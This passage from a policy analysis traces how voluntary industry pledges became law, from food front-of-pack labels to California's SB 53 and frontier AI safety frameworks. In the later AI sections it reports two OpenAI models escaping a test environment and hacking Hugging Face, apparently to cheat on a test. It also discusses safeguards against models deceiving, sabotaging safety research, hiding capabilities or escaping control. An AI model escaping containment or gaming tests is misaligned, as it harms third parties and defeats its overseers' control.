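| Nutrients to limit | Saturated fat, sodium, total sugars | Saturated and trans fats, sodium, added sugars | Saturated fat, sodium, added sugars |
| Calories | Yes | Yes | Not in the required box |
| Nutrients to encourage | Up to two | None | None |
| Verdict on the food | None | Zero to three points | "Low", "Med" or "High" for each nutrient |
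| Products covered | Those the company chooses | All packaged food | Most packaged food |

The Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) said it was responding to a request from Michelle Obama, then First Lady, for clearer labels, and that shoppers wanted facts so that they could decide for themselves. Both claims may be true. But the companies chose a label that did not rate how healthy a food was just as official advisers at the Institute of Medicine were working on one that did, and the companies got theirs into shops first. Any firm following the institute's work could have seen that a rule might come.

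One difference between the designs, whether they show a percentage of the daily limit for added sugars, has an innocent explanation. In 2011 American companies did not have to disclose how much sugar they added to a food, and the FDA set no daily limit for added sugars until 2016. A label that used only existing figures could not have shown that percentage.

The lack of a verdict on whether the amounts are high or low matters more, because experiments suggest that a verdict helps shoppers most. In a randomised trial published in 2012, Christina Roberto and colleagues showed American adults either Facts Up Front or labels with red, amber and green for each nutrient. The people who saw the colours did better on measures of nutrition knowledge. A large review by Kelly and colleagues, which the Australian and New Zealand food regulator (FSANZ) relies on in its *Call for submissions* (2026), found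 that labels that interpret the figures affect people's choices more than labels that only state them. In the FDA's 2023 experiment with nearly 10,000 adults, the best design was a black-and-white box that gave each amount as a percentage of the daily limit together with a word such as "High".

The example of the FDA's proposed box in Food Engineering's *FDA Could Finalize Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Rule in Spring 2026* shows a food with 18 percent of the daily limit for saturated fat ("Med"), 37 percent for sodium ("High") and 5 percent for added sugars ("Low"). The box looks a little like Facts Up Front, the industry's voluntary label, which also uses percentages and no traffic-light colours. I would not say the law copied the pledge, however, because the FDA had test results to support both choices and added the ratings that the industry had left out.

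Facts Up Front may have done more to delay a rule than to shape one. Fourteen years passed between the institute's second report and the end of the comment period on the FDA's proposal, and throughout, companies could point to a label that many of them already used. This is consistent with companies using the scheme to forestall a rule. But the FDA also spent several of those years redesigning the nutrition panel on the back of the packet, and the industry's scheme may have had little to do with which label the agency took up first.

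The proposal is still not law, and the latest delay has at least as much to do with politics as with the industry. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, among its last acts (Gartner, Klock and Reynolds, 2025, *FDA's New Year, New Rules*). The FDA had hoped to finish by spring 2026, but in March the law firm Keller and Heckman (2026) reported that senior officials seemed to be reassessing it. In June Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wanted a new approach that would help shoppers avoid ultra-processed food, perhaps with a traffic light (Crawford, 2026, *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition*). Jerold Mande, who led the design of the original nutrition panel, doubted that this would work, pointing out that a traffic light with two or three lamps lit would confuse a driver (Bloomberg Government, *RFK Jr.'s Goal of Food Label Warning System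 Has Long Road Ahead*).

The government has since published a draft definition of ultra-processed food. Mayne (2026), a former FDA official, wrote in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* on 3 December that the FDA could have finished the nutrition label first. Mayne thinks the label should now be a top priority.

### Daily amounts in Europe

European food companies had fought over the same choice a few years earlier. In 2006 the British food regulator recommended traffic-light colours on the front of the packet. The European industry's trade body promoted a label showing a portion's share of an adult's daily amount of calories, fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt. The European Parliament rejected compulsory traffic lights in 2010, and the 2011 EU regulation on food information required only a table of figures, which companies usually print on the back.

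The regulation lets companies repeat the main figures on the front of the pack and show them as percentages of daily reference amounts. These are 2,000 kilocalories, 70 grams of fat, 20 of saturated fat, 90 of sugars and 6 of salt, the same amounts the industry had been using. They drew on ordinary dietary advice, so an official committee starting from scratch might have chosen similar ones. The industry gained more from the lack of any requirement to use colours, which might have put shoppers off. But the regulation also lets governments recommend their own voluntary designs, and in 2013 Britain adopted one that combined the industry's percentages with traffic-light colours.

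The European companies clearly had a law in mind, since the Commission proposed the regulation in 2008 and they lobbied on it for three years. This is weaker evidence of what companies expected in 2006, when they had a more immediate reason to print percentages. They wanted to avoid printing red traffic-light labels.

### The Health Star Rating

Ministers in Australia and New Zealand told companies what would trigger a labelling law. The Health Star Rating rates packaged food from half a star to five stars. A formula counts energy, saturated fat, sugars and sodium against a food, and protein, fibre, fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes in its favour. Ministers endorsed the rating in June 2014 as a voluntary scheme, initially for five years.

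Governments, companies, health experts and consumer groups designed the stars together from 2012. The Australian Food and Grocery Council (AFGC), the manufacturers' trade body, had "a central role", according to AFGC's *FSANZ Call for Submissions 1* (2026), and supplied data on the composition of foods for the modelling. It had good reason to foresee a mandate, because the official review that led to the scheme had proposed traffic lights in 2011 that would be voluntary at first. Governments rejected the traffic lights, but everyone who designed the alternative knew that it might not stay voluntary.

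AFGC also had its own daily-amount label, much like the European one, and part of it survived. Companies could print the stars alone or add figures for energy and nutrients, with energy as a percentage of daily intake. When FSANZ examined more than 8,000 labelled foods in late 2025, 71 percent had only the stars on the front. This suggests that the industry had little interest in the extra figures, even if they were a concession to it.

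In December 2019, after a five-year review, ministers kept the scheme voluntary but set targets. They would consider making the stars compulsory if companies had not put them on 70 percent of intended products by November 2025. The table combines figures from Health Star Rating's *Uptake reports and targets* and the Food Ministers' Meeting (2026).

| November | Target | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
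| 2023 | 50% | 32% | 30% |
| 2024 | 60% | 35% | 33% |
| 2025 | 70% | 39% | 36% |

Companies were also selective about which products carried the stars. The George Institute's *Mandatory Health Star Ratings* covers more than 21,000 products and reports stars on 61 percent of those that earned five, but on only 24 percent of those that earned three or fewer. Only 16 percent of half-star products showed their rating, according to B2B News (2025). The higher energy, freight and labour costs of the past five years, which AFGC mentions, may explain slow progress in general, but they don't explain the selection, because printing half a star costs as much as printing five. Companies were mostly using the stars to advertise their higher-rated products, as the view that pledges serve other audiences would predict.

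A public threat with a deadline had surprisingly little effect. This is weaker evidence against forestalling than it looks, because the way ministers framed the threat gave each company little reason to respond. They judged the industry as a whole, so a manufacturer with one percent of the products could have labelled all of them and raised the total by at most one percentage point. It would also have had to show low ratings on some of its own food while its competitors hid theirs. By late 2023, uptake was 32 percent, so far below the final target that extra labels were unlikely to prevent a law. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, too, voluntary effort is wasted if it falls short of what would prevent the law.

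Waiting for a mandate cannot have been companies' main response, because label uptake rose slightly faster in the last year, after ministers had asked for preparatory work in July 2024. Some companies may still have held off because they expected a mandate and wanted to redesign their packets only once. Australia's banking association similarly put off a promise on buy now, pay later until the government had decided on regulation.

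In February 2026 a majority of ministers asked the regulator to prepare a proposal to make the health stars compulsory, but they have not made a final decision. A draft rule is open for comment until 23 December 2026. FSANZ's *P1067 Health Star Rating System* proposes a transition of at least three years, followed by two more years for selling old stock. In April, FSANZ (2026) published a timetable in which its board would approve the rule by late April 2027 and ministers would receive it in May, but the second consultation started about six weeks late.

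The table compares the voluntary scheme with the regulator's first proposal, from May 2026, and AFGC's reply. The regulator has since revised some of the details but says the intent is the same.

| Term | Voluntary scheme | Proposal, May 2026 | AFGC's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | The company chooses | Most packaged food sold in shops | Accepts in principle, with conditions |
| Formula | Six food categories | Same basis, with some changes | Keep the current one |
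| Design | Stars, with or without extra figures | Stars only | Accepts, with room for extra voluntary information |
| Calcium a drink needs to count as dairy | 80 mg per serving | 100 mg per 100 ml | Keep 80 mg per serving |
| Packs of several varieties | May show an average rating | Lowest rating on the front, or one for each food | Accepts, but wants clearer drafting |
| Colours that interpret the rating | None | None for now; separate study later | Opposes |

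The law would therefore adopt a design that the industry helped to write, and AFGC is defending most of it. Details such as the calcium test still matter. A 250 ml flavoured milk now needs 80 mg of calcium to count as a dairy drink. The May proposal would raise this to 250 mg, and a drink that failed would move to the general drinks category, where the formula uses different scales.

Health groups disagree about the formula. The regulator found that the formula matched the dietary guidelines for 79 percent of products, giving at least three stars to foods that the guidelines recommend and fewer to those that people should limit. But 27 percent of the foods to limit, including some crisps and snack bars, got three stars or more. Some health groups therefore oppose making the scheme compulsory without improvements. Ministers had told the regulator not to fully review the formula. That instruction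 helps companies whose products already do well under it, but ministers may simply have wanted to avoid several more years of argument.

The evidence here does not show that AFGC bargained for a lenient formula in 2012 because it expected a mandate. The minutes of the design committees would be the place to look. AFGC's present support is easy to explain, because a manufacturer that already prints its low ratings would gain if competitors had to print theirs. The regulator reports that most companies still prefer a voluntary scheme, though some want certainty and the same rules for everyone. Companies that have shown stars only on their best products would lose the most, since the proposal would no longer let them choose which products to label.

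## Frontier AI: how company safety policies became law

Australia and New Zealand may soon make food companies print a rating that their industry helped to design. California instead requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and can fine those that don't. These rules began as voluntary pledges, and one of the people who devised the pledges has explained what he hoped lawmakers would do with them.

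### From pledges to statutes

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The companies had therefore acknowledged in writing that such regulations might follow. But they had agreed on the wording with the government, and it does not show that they expected a law to copy their promises.

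Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and other developers soon wrote frontier AI frameworks of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies made joint commitments about such frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories. Their promises included withholding any model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

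The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail about how to do this, so a code of practice supplies it. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which makes it close to a safe harbour. The code is less clearly a company pledge than the Seoul commitments, because independent experts led the drafting. But Oxford researchers cited by CSIS found that it had much in common with the frameworks companies had already published.

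In California, State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois had approved SB 315 by mid-2026.

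Lawmakers said that SB 53 drew on companies' voluntary commitments, whereas their use of industry text for refrigerators or food labels has to be inferred from similar terms. In a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and explained that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The legislature found in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough.

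### A testbed for regulation

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In a 2026 account, he recalled wanting the policies to build agreement about the risks and to make companies work harder on safeguards, because falling short of a published standard would embarrass them.

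He also wanted the voluntary practices to serve as a testbed for regulation. If many developers adopted a safeguard, or agreed that it mattered, lawmakers would find it easier to require. He hoped that lawmakers would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum if the political will for regulation was strong, but if it was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

Few industries offer so clear a statement that voluntary pledges were expected to become law, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. Karnofsky wrote it while defending a revision that loosened Anthropic's policy, so he had reason to stress aims that didn't depend on unbreakable promises. But METR's 2023 introduction to the idea had already described the policies as a first step towards stricter rules, so he did not invent this aim afterwards. More seriously, Karnofsky and METR were proposing the idea to companies,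 and the executives who adopted it may have cared more about their staff, their customers or keeping regulators away.

Anyone who hopes that a pledge will become a legal minimum has reason to make it ambitious and specific, which is the opposite of what the ratchet view predicts. METR did advise developers to leave themselves some flexibility, but this protected cautious companies from competitors rather than from a future statute. A company could continue despite the risks if its rivals were pressing ahead and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation.

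When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it described the result more modestly, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. This is compatible with Karnofsky's hope, since a floor can match what the leading companies already do. But SB 53 sets a floor only for having and publishing a framework, not for the safeguards in it.

### What SB 53 requires

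The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of these outcomes in a single incident:

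- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 is an own-promise law. A company must follow whatever it puts in its framework, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, but the law doesn't specify which tests or safeguards the company must use.

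Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

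A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. For a company that barely passes the revenue threshold, a single maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For a first offence, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

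A company can change its framework whenever it likes. It must review the document at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law doesn't prevent the new version from being weaker. If a company has promised that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the state can fine it for skipping the test. But the company can skip the test without breaking its framework if it first removes the promise and publishes its reasons.

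### How the bill changed

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added the main duties on developers on 8 July. On 16 July the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered further amendments, described in its staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They added a revenue threshold of $100 million, annual outside audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million and a duty to disclose whether a company could shut its models down. The analysis traces the $100 million figure, which did not stay in the bill, to a proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July.

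The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) suggest that legislators removed the audits shortly before they rewrote the bill on 5 September. The rewrite left the bill close to its final form, and the Senate accepted it by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A second staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) from September, lists the cuts and says legislators made them "to address opposition concerns".

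The two analyses reproduce letters that show what some opponents wanted. The table compares the law that passed with what the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations requested in July.

| Request in July | Law as passed |
|---|---|
| Don't make companies describe their protocols "in specific detail" | A company describes how it "approaches" each subject |
| Accept existing model cards instead of a new report | Accepted |
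| Don't let the attorney general redefine who is covered | A state department makes recommendations to the legislature |
| Leave out public information and harms to which the model did not materially contribute | Left out |
| Penalise false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Don't define contractors as employees | Contractors lose whistleblower protection |
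| Base coverage on a model's risk, not its developer's size | Refused |
| Allow 60 days to correct a breach | Refused |

The trade groups got most of what they asked for. On contractors, the law went further than their proposal, which was to protect contractors under a different label. The dates and the official explanation for the cuts both suggest industry pressure, but others were lobbying too, so the trade groups' letter may not have caused every change.

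The change in the level of detail matters most for judging whether firms expect their pledges to become law. In July the groups argued that publishing a protocol shouldn't leave a developer "beholden to use specific mitigation techniques" when a more effective one came along. A law that holds firms to their own promises creates this fear, and the industry stated it before the law existed. The groups asked for permission to be less specific, got it, and thanked Wiener in September for the change. They also had a good security argument, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker.

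Dropping the audits had a similar effect. Auditors would have checked whether a company was following its protocol and reported any passage too unclear to check, which would have discouraged vague promises. It is not clear who wanted the audits removed. The July letter doesn't mention them, but it addressed a version of the bill that did not yet include them, and they had been removed by the time of the groups' September letter. There was a respectable case against them, because commenters on the governor's expert report had warned that AI auditing was still immature.

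Not every change helped companies. The July version limited the fine for a harmless, unknowing violation to $10,000 and gave a first offender 30 days to fix it. The final law has no grace period and caps the fine for any violation at $1 million, although the amount must reflect how serious the violation is. The trade groups complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

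Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the rewrite, and was not on the committee's list of supporters in July. When it described SB 53 as existing practice, it was therefore describing the narrowed bill. But in the same announcement, Anthropic called for developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and for regulators to be able to update the rules. The rewrite had just weakened the bill on both points. A company that feared being held to its own framework would have little reason to ask for these changes, though Anthropic risked little by asking when the bill was almost finished.

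### What other laws kept

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The table shows what happened to these and other provisions in the four bills that reached a governor or became law.

| Provision | California SB 1047, vetoed | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final | Illinois SB 315 |
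|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, assess and reduce risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use outside evaluators | Yes | Only disclose whether it did | Only disclose whether it did | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

New York narrowed its bill much as California had. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final Act has no such ban and uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. CSIS says an earlier requirement for outside evaluation met "fierce opposition". CSIS suggests that once California had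 settled on a less controversial text, other states moved quickly towards it.

The provisions that survived everywhere are the ones that leading companies had already promised to follow. One explanation is that legislators copied the pledges. Another is that they started with longer lists of requirements and industry opposition removed whatever companies were not already doing. The history of SB 53 fits the second explanation better, at least for audits and the level of detail. CSIS offers a third explanation, that pledges and laws developed together because the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on all of them. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The 10²⁶ threshold came from government, in an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023.

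Some rules went beyond existing practice, however. Illinois kept compulsory outside evaluation and put duties on the evaluators. The EU code also requires outside evaluation, except for models similar to ones already considered safe and for developers that can't find a suitable expert. Companies objected that the code's requirement went beyond the AI Act.

California and New York turned the less demanding Seoul promises into duties for every large developer, but they did not do the same for the most demanding one, to withhold a model with unacceptable risks. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, but CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it to do so. Under SB 53, a large developer must keep the promise to withhold only if it repeats that promise in its own framework, and the duty lasts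 at least until it changes the framework.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill built around the same basic duties. It would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A uniform national rule would suit large developers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones.

### Whom the law burdens

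The revenue threshold in SB 53 suggests that established companies didn't shape the law to keep newcomers out. A start-up with revenues below $500 million doesn't need a framework, even if it trains a very powerful model. It must only publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. Between July and September, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more small firms.

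The trade associations objected unsuccessfully to this exemption. They argued that a small developer could build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The governor's experts had also advised against thresholds based on company size. Covering smaller developers would also have suited their larger rivals.

The law could still favour some large companies over others, because a developer that already had a framework could adapt it, while one without had to write one from scratch. But writing a policy costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a developer starting from scratch could choose promises that were easy to keep. A law that lets each company set its own standard is therefore a poor way to raise rivals' costs as much as Puller's model requires.

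A law that required particular safeguards would be better, and OpenAI has since asked for one. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, warning Newsom in a public letter about compliance costs for small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". In August 2026 it called for California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter security requirements throughout development.

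OpenAI had a strong safety reason for changing its mind. In July two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. Less than a month later the company said a forthcoming model had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The proposed rules directly address this kind of danger.

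The competitive explanation depends on the cost of compliance. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar rules would burden smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones. OpenAI made much the same point about small companies in its 2025 letter, so it clearly understood this effect. Kimura added that the rules might also be necessary for safety.

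Whether the new duties would create a moat depends on which companies they cover. If they applied only above the $500 million line, they would fall on OpenAI's large competitors and spare the start-ups Kimura had in mind. OpenAI might still gain, because it had already paid for many of the safeguards and its large competitors might not have. But a company that just didn't want to bear those costs alone would ask for the same law. Better evidence of OpenAI's motive would be whether it supported an exemption for small developers, as its 2025 letter implied it should, and whether it still wanted the rules if they required safeguards it had not yet built.

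## Frontier AI: whether pledges weakened once they could be enforced

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. If developers feared fines, their promises should have become weaker or vaguer as the date approached. The framework Anthropic wrote for the law was vaguer than its voluntary policy, and two months later Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy too. The second change is harder to attribute to the law, because the law was not enforcing the voluntary policy.

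### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In the White House commitments of 2023, developers made promises that no American AI law required them to keep. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies that eventually signed had kept their word. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

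The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13. A lost point means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish little such evidence. Developers also have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights, which may explain why weight security had the lowest average, 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring nothing. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the 34 percent average on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a reward scheme works only if people hear about it.

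Some promises were too vague to score confidently. The companies had agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and in the same sentence to advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They say ambiguous wording was a core source of the scorers' initial disagreements. Vague promises were common well before SB 53, so finding vague wording in a 2026 framework does not show that the law caused it.

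The text also changed within its first two months. In the July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any yet released. A company that stayed behind the leaders could therefore sign without those promises ever applying to its models. When eight more companies signed in September, the threshold became each company's own most advanced model. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also recognised that companies have different responsibilities and that managing risk depends on what each system can do.

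The September text covered more models and left more to each company's judgement. The new signatories, rather than any new law, explain the change. They included IBM, Adobe and Palantir, whose businesses are quite different from OpenAI's. As with the carmakers' braking pledge, a text may become looser simply because more kinds of company have to accept it.

### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The company could have used its existing Responsible Scaling Policy for this. Instead, it said the older document would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and describe best practice even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version.

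| Subject | Scaling policy until February 2026 | Compliance framework, December 2025 | Scaling policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Binding under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Dangerous capabilities | Thresholds, each tied to required safeguards | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control | Recommendations for what every developer should have to show |
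| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, though Anthropic reserved the right to revise this if rivals did not do the same | No binding safeguards attached to the tiers | No automatic pause; Anthropic explains the risk in a published report |
| Protecting model weights | Requirements that rise with capability | A description of Anthropic's approach | Goals in a roadmap, which Anthropic can change |

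The account of the tiers in the third column comes from a critic, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she calls the compliance framework "vague and discretionary" and accuses Anthropic of treating the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments.

The December documents are the best evidence that enforceability makes promises vaguer. For two months, one company had two texts on the same risks, and it put the detailed commitments in the one the state could not enforce. This resembles the Australian banks' practice of keeping much of their detail in guidelines outside the code. It also matches the prediction that a firm afraid of being held to its pledge will keep doing the work but describe it more loosely.

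There are more innocent explanations, however. Under SB 53, a company must describe its approach to a list of subjects, so a document written in response will naturally contain descriptions. Anthropic also meant the framework to meet other regulatory requirements, which favours general wording.

By December, Anthropic had been working on the third version of its scaling policy for months. If it had used the old policy as its legal framework, it would have written the pause into a binding document shortly before removing it. Anthropic may therefore have kept the framework thin to accommodate the new policy rather than to avoid being bound by the old one. Testing this would require comparing the framework line by line with the February version of the policy. If Anthropic made definite promises in February that it had left out of the legal document, enforceability is the likelier reason. If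 the two are equally loose, the planned revision explains the December text just as well.

The fine alone is unlikely to have worried Anthropic. Gallagher cites a reported annual revenue rate of nearly $20 billion for the company at the time. At that rate, it earns $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, in less than half an hour. She gives the small fine as a reason why the law does little to deter developers. But if she is right, the fine is also too small to explain why a company would make fewer promises. Lawyers at a company known for caution may have worried more about the embarrassment of breaking a safety law.

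### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues that the old policy had set targets Anthropic could not reach. People generally understood it to require the company to protect its models' weights against state-backed thieves once the models passed certain thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar.

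He also thought the policy distorted Anthropic's assessments of its own models. If staff found that a model had crossed a threshold, the company would have to slow down while its competitors carried on. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" (quoted by Gallagher) to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think it led anyone to an unreasonable conclusion. The evidence was often ambiguous enough that such pressure could affect the findings. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

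The new policy requires Anthropic to publish risk reports that cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety work that it considers ambitious but achievable. It must commission outside reviews of the reports only once its models reach a very high level of capability, although it planned to start earlier. Karnofsky accepts that the text doesn't force a company to make these documents good, but he hopes that outsiders will compare them and embarrass the companies that publish poor ones.

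Karnofsky dates his push for the change to February 2025, when SB 53 was only a month old and did not yet contain its main duties on developers. This makes it less likely that enforceability was the original reason for the revision. It does not rule it out, because SB 1047 had reached the governor's desk in 2024 and Karnofsky had hoped since 2023 that voluntary policies would feed into regulation. The executives who agreed to the change a year later may also have had different reasons from his.

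The order of events provides a stronger argument. By the end of December, Anthropic had already put its legal promises in a separate document. If it was mainly worried that California would enforce the pause, that step had dealt with the problem, and it could have left its voluntary policy alone. Instead, it later removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy, which SB 53 did not bind it to follow. Some legal risk remained, since the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them. But a company can announce a plan to pause and later announce that it has changed the plan without making a false statement.

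Karnofsky's account contains clear evidence of holding back, but because of critics rather than a statute. He says he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable. In the ratchet models, a firm holds back because a regulator will raise its target. Here, critics create a similar incentive by treating the first version of a policy as a minimum. Anyone who writes a frontier AI framework after watching Anthropic's experience has a reason to promise less, whether or not a law applies.

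Anthropic also kept its more demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky wants them to be rules that the company could ask governments to impose on every developer if governments became willing. A firm that feared any codification would not publish such a list, but one that was unwilling to follow the standards alone might well do so, for the same reason that DuPont wanted its foreign competitors bound by limits on CFCs. However, the recommendations place little burden on Anthropic while few politicians are inclined to adopt them.

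### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of the scaling policy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

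OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had found no sign of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but said it had no definitive test and was relying on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

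If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke a fairly specific promise that it could have rewritten beforehand under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company that saw its framework as a serious legal risk should have noticed the clause before the launch. On this reading, the prospect of enforcement had too little effect on OpenAI, or at least on the people who checked the release.

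By OpenAI's reading, it kept its promise, but outsiders can hardly check. The safeguards would depend on a capability that OpenAI measures with tests it considers provisional, and OpenAI decides whether the results are good enough. This can protect the company even if its lawyers didn't plan it. LinkedIn complained about open-ended terms in the EU disinformation code when independent auditors were about to interpret them. SB 53 provides for no such auditor, so the company that wrote an unclear clause is the first to interpret it.

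Several outside readers found the clause clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told his followers that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher cites two other AI-policy writers who agreed with him. She also reports that OpenAI announced "associated safeguards" in the introduction to the model's safety report but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This suggests someone at OpenAI had seen the problem before the release.

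OpenAI explained its narrower reading of the clause in that safety report. A researcher who compared only successive editions of the framework would miss this, because the company could reduce what the clause required without rewording it.

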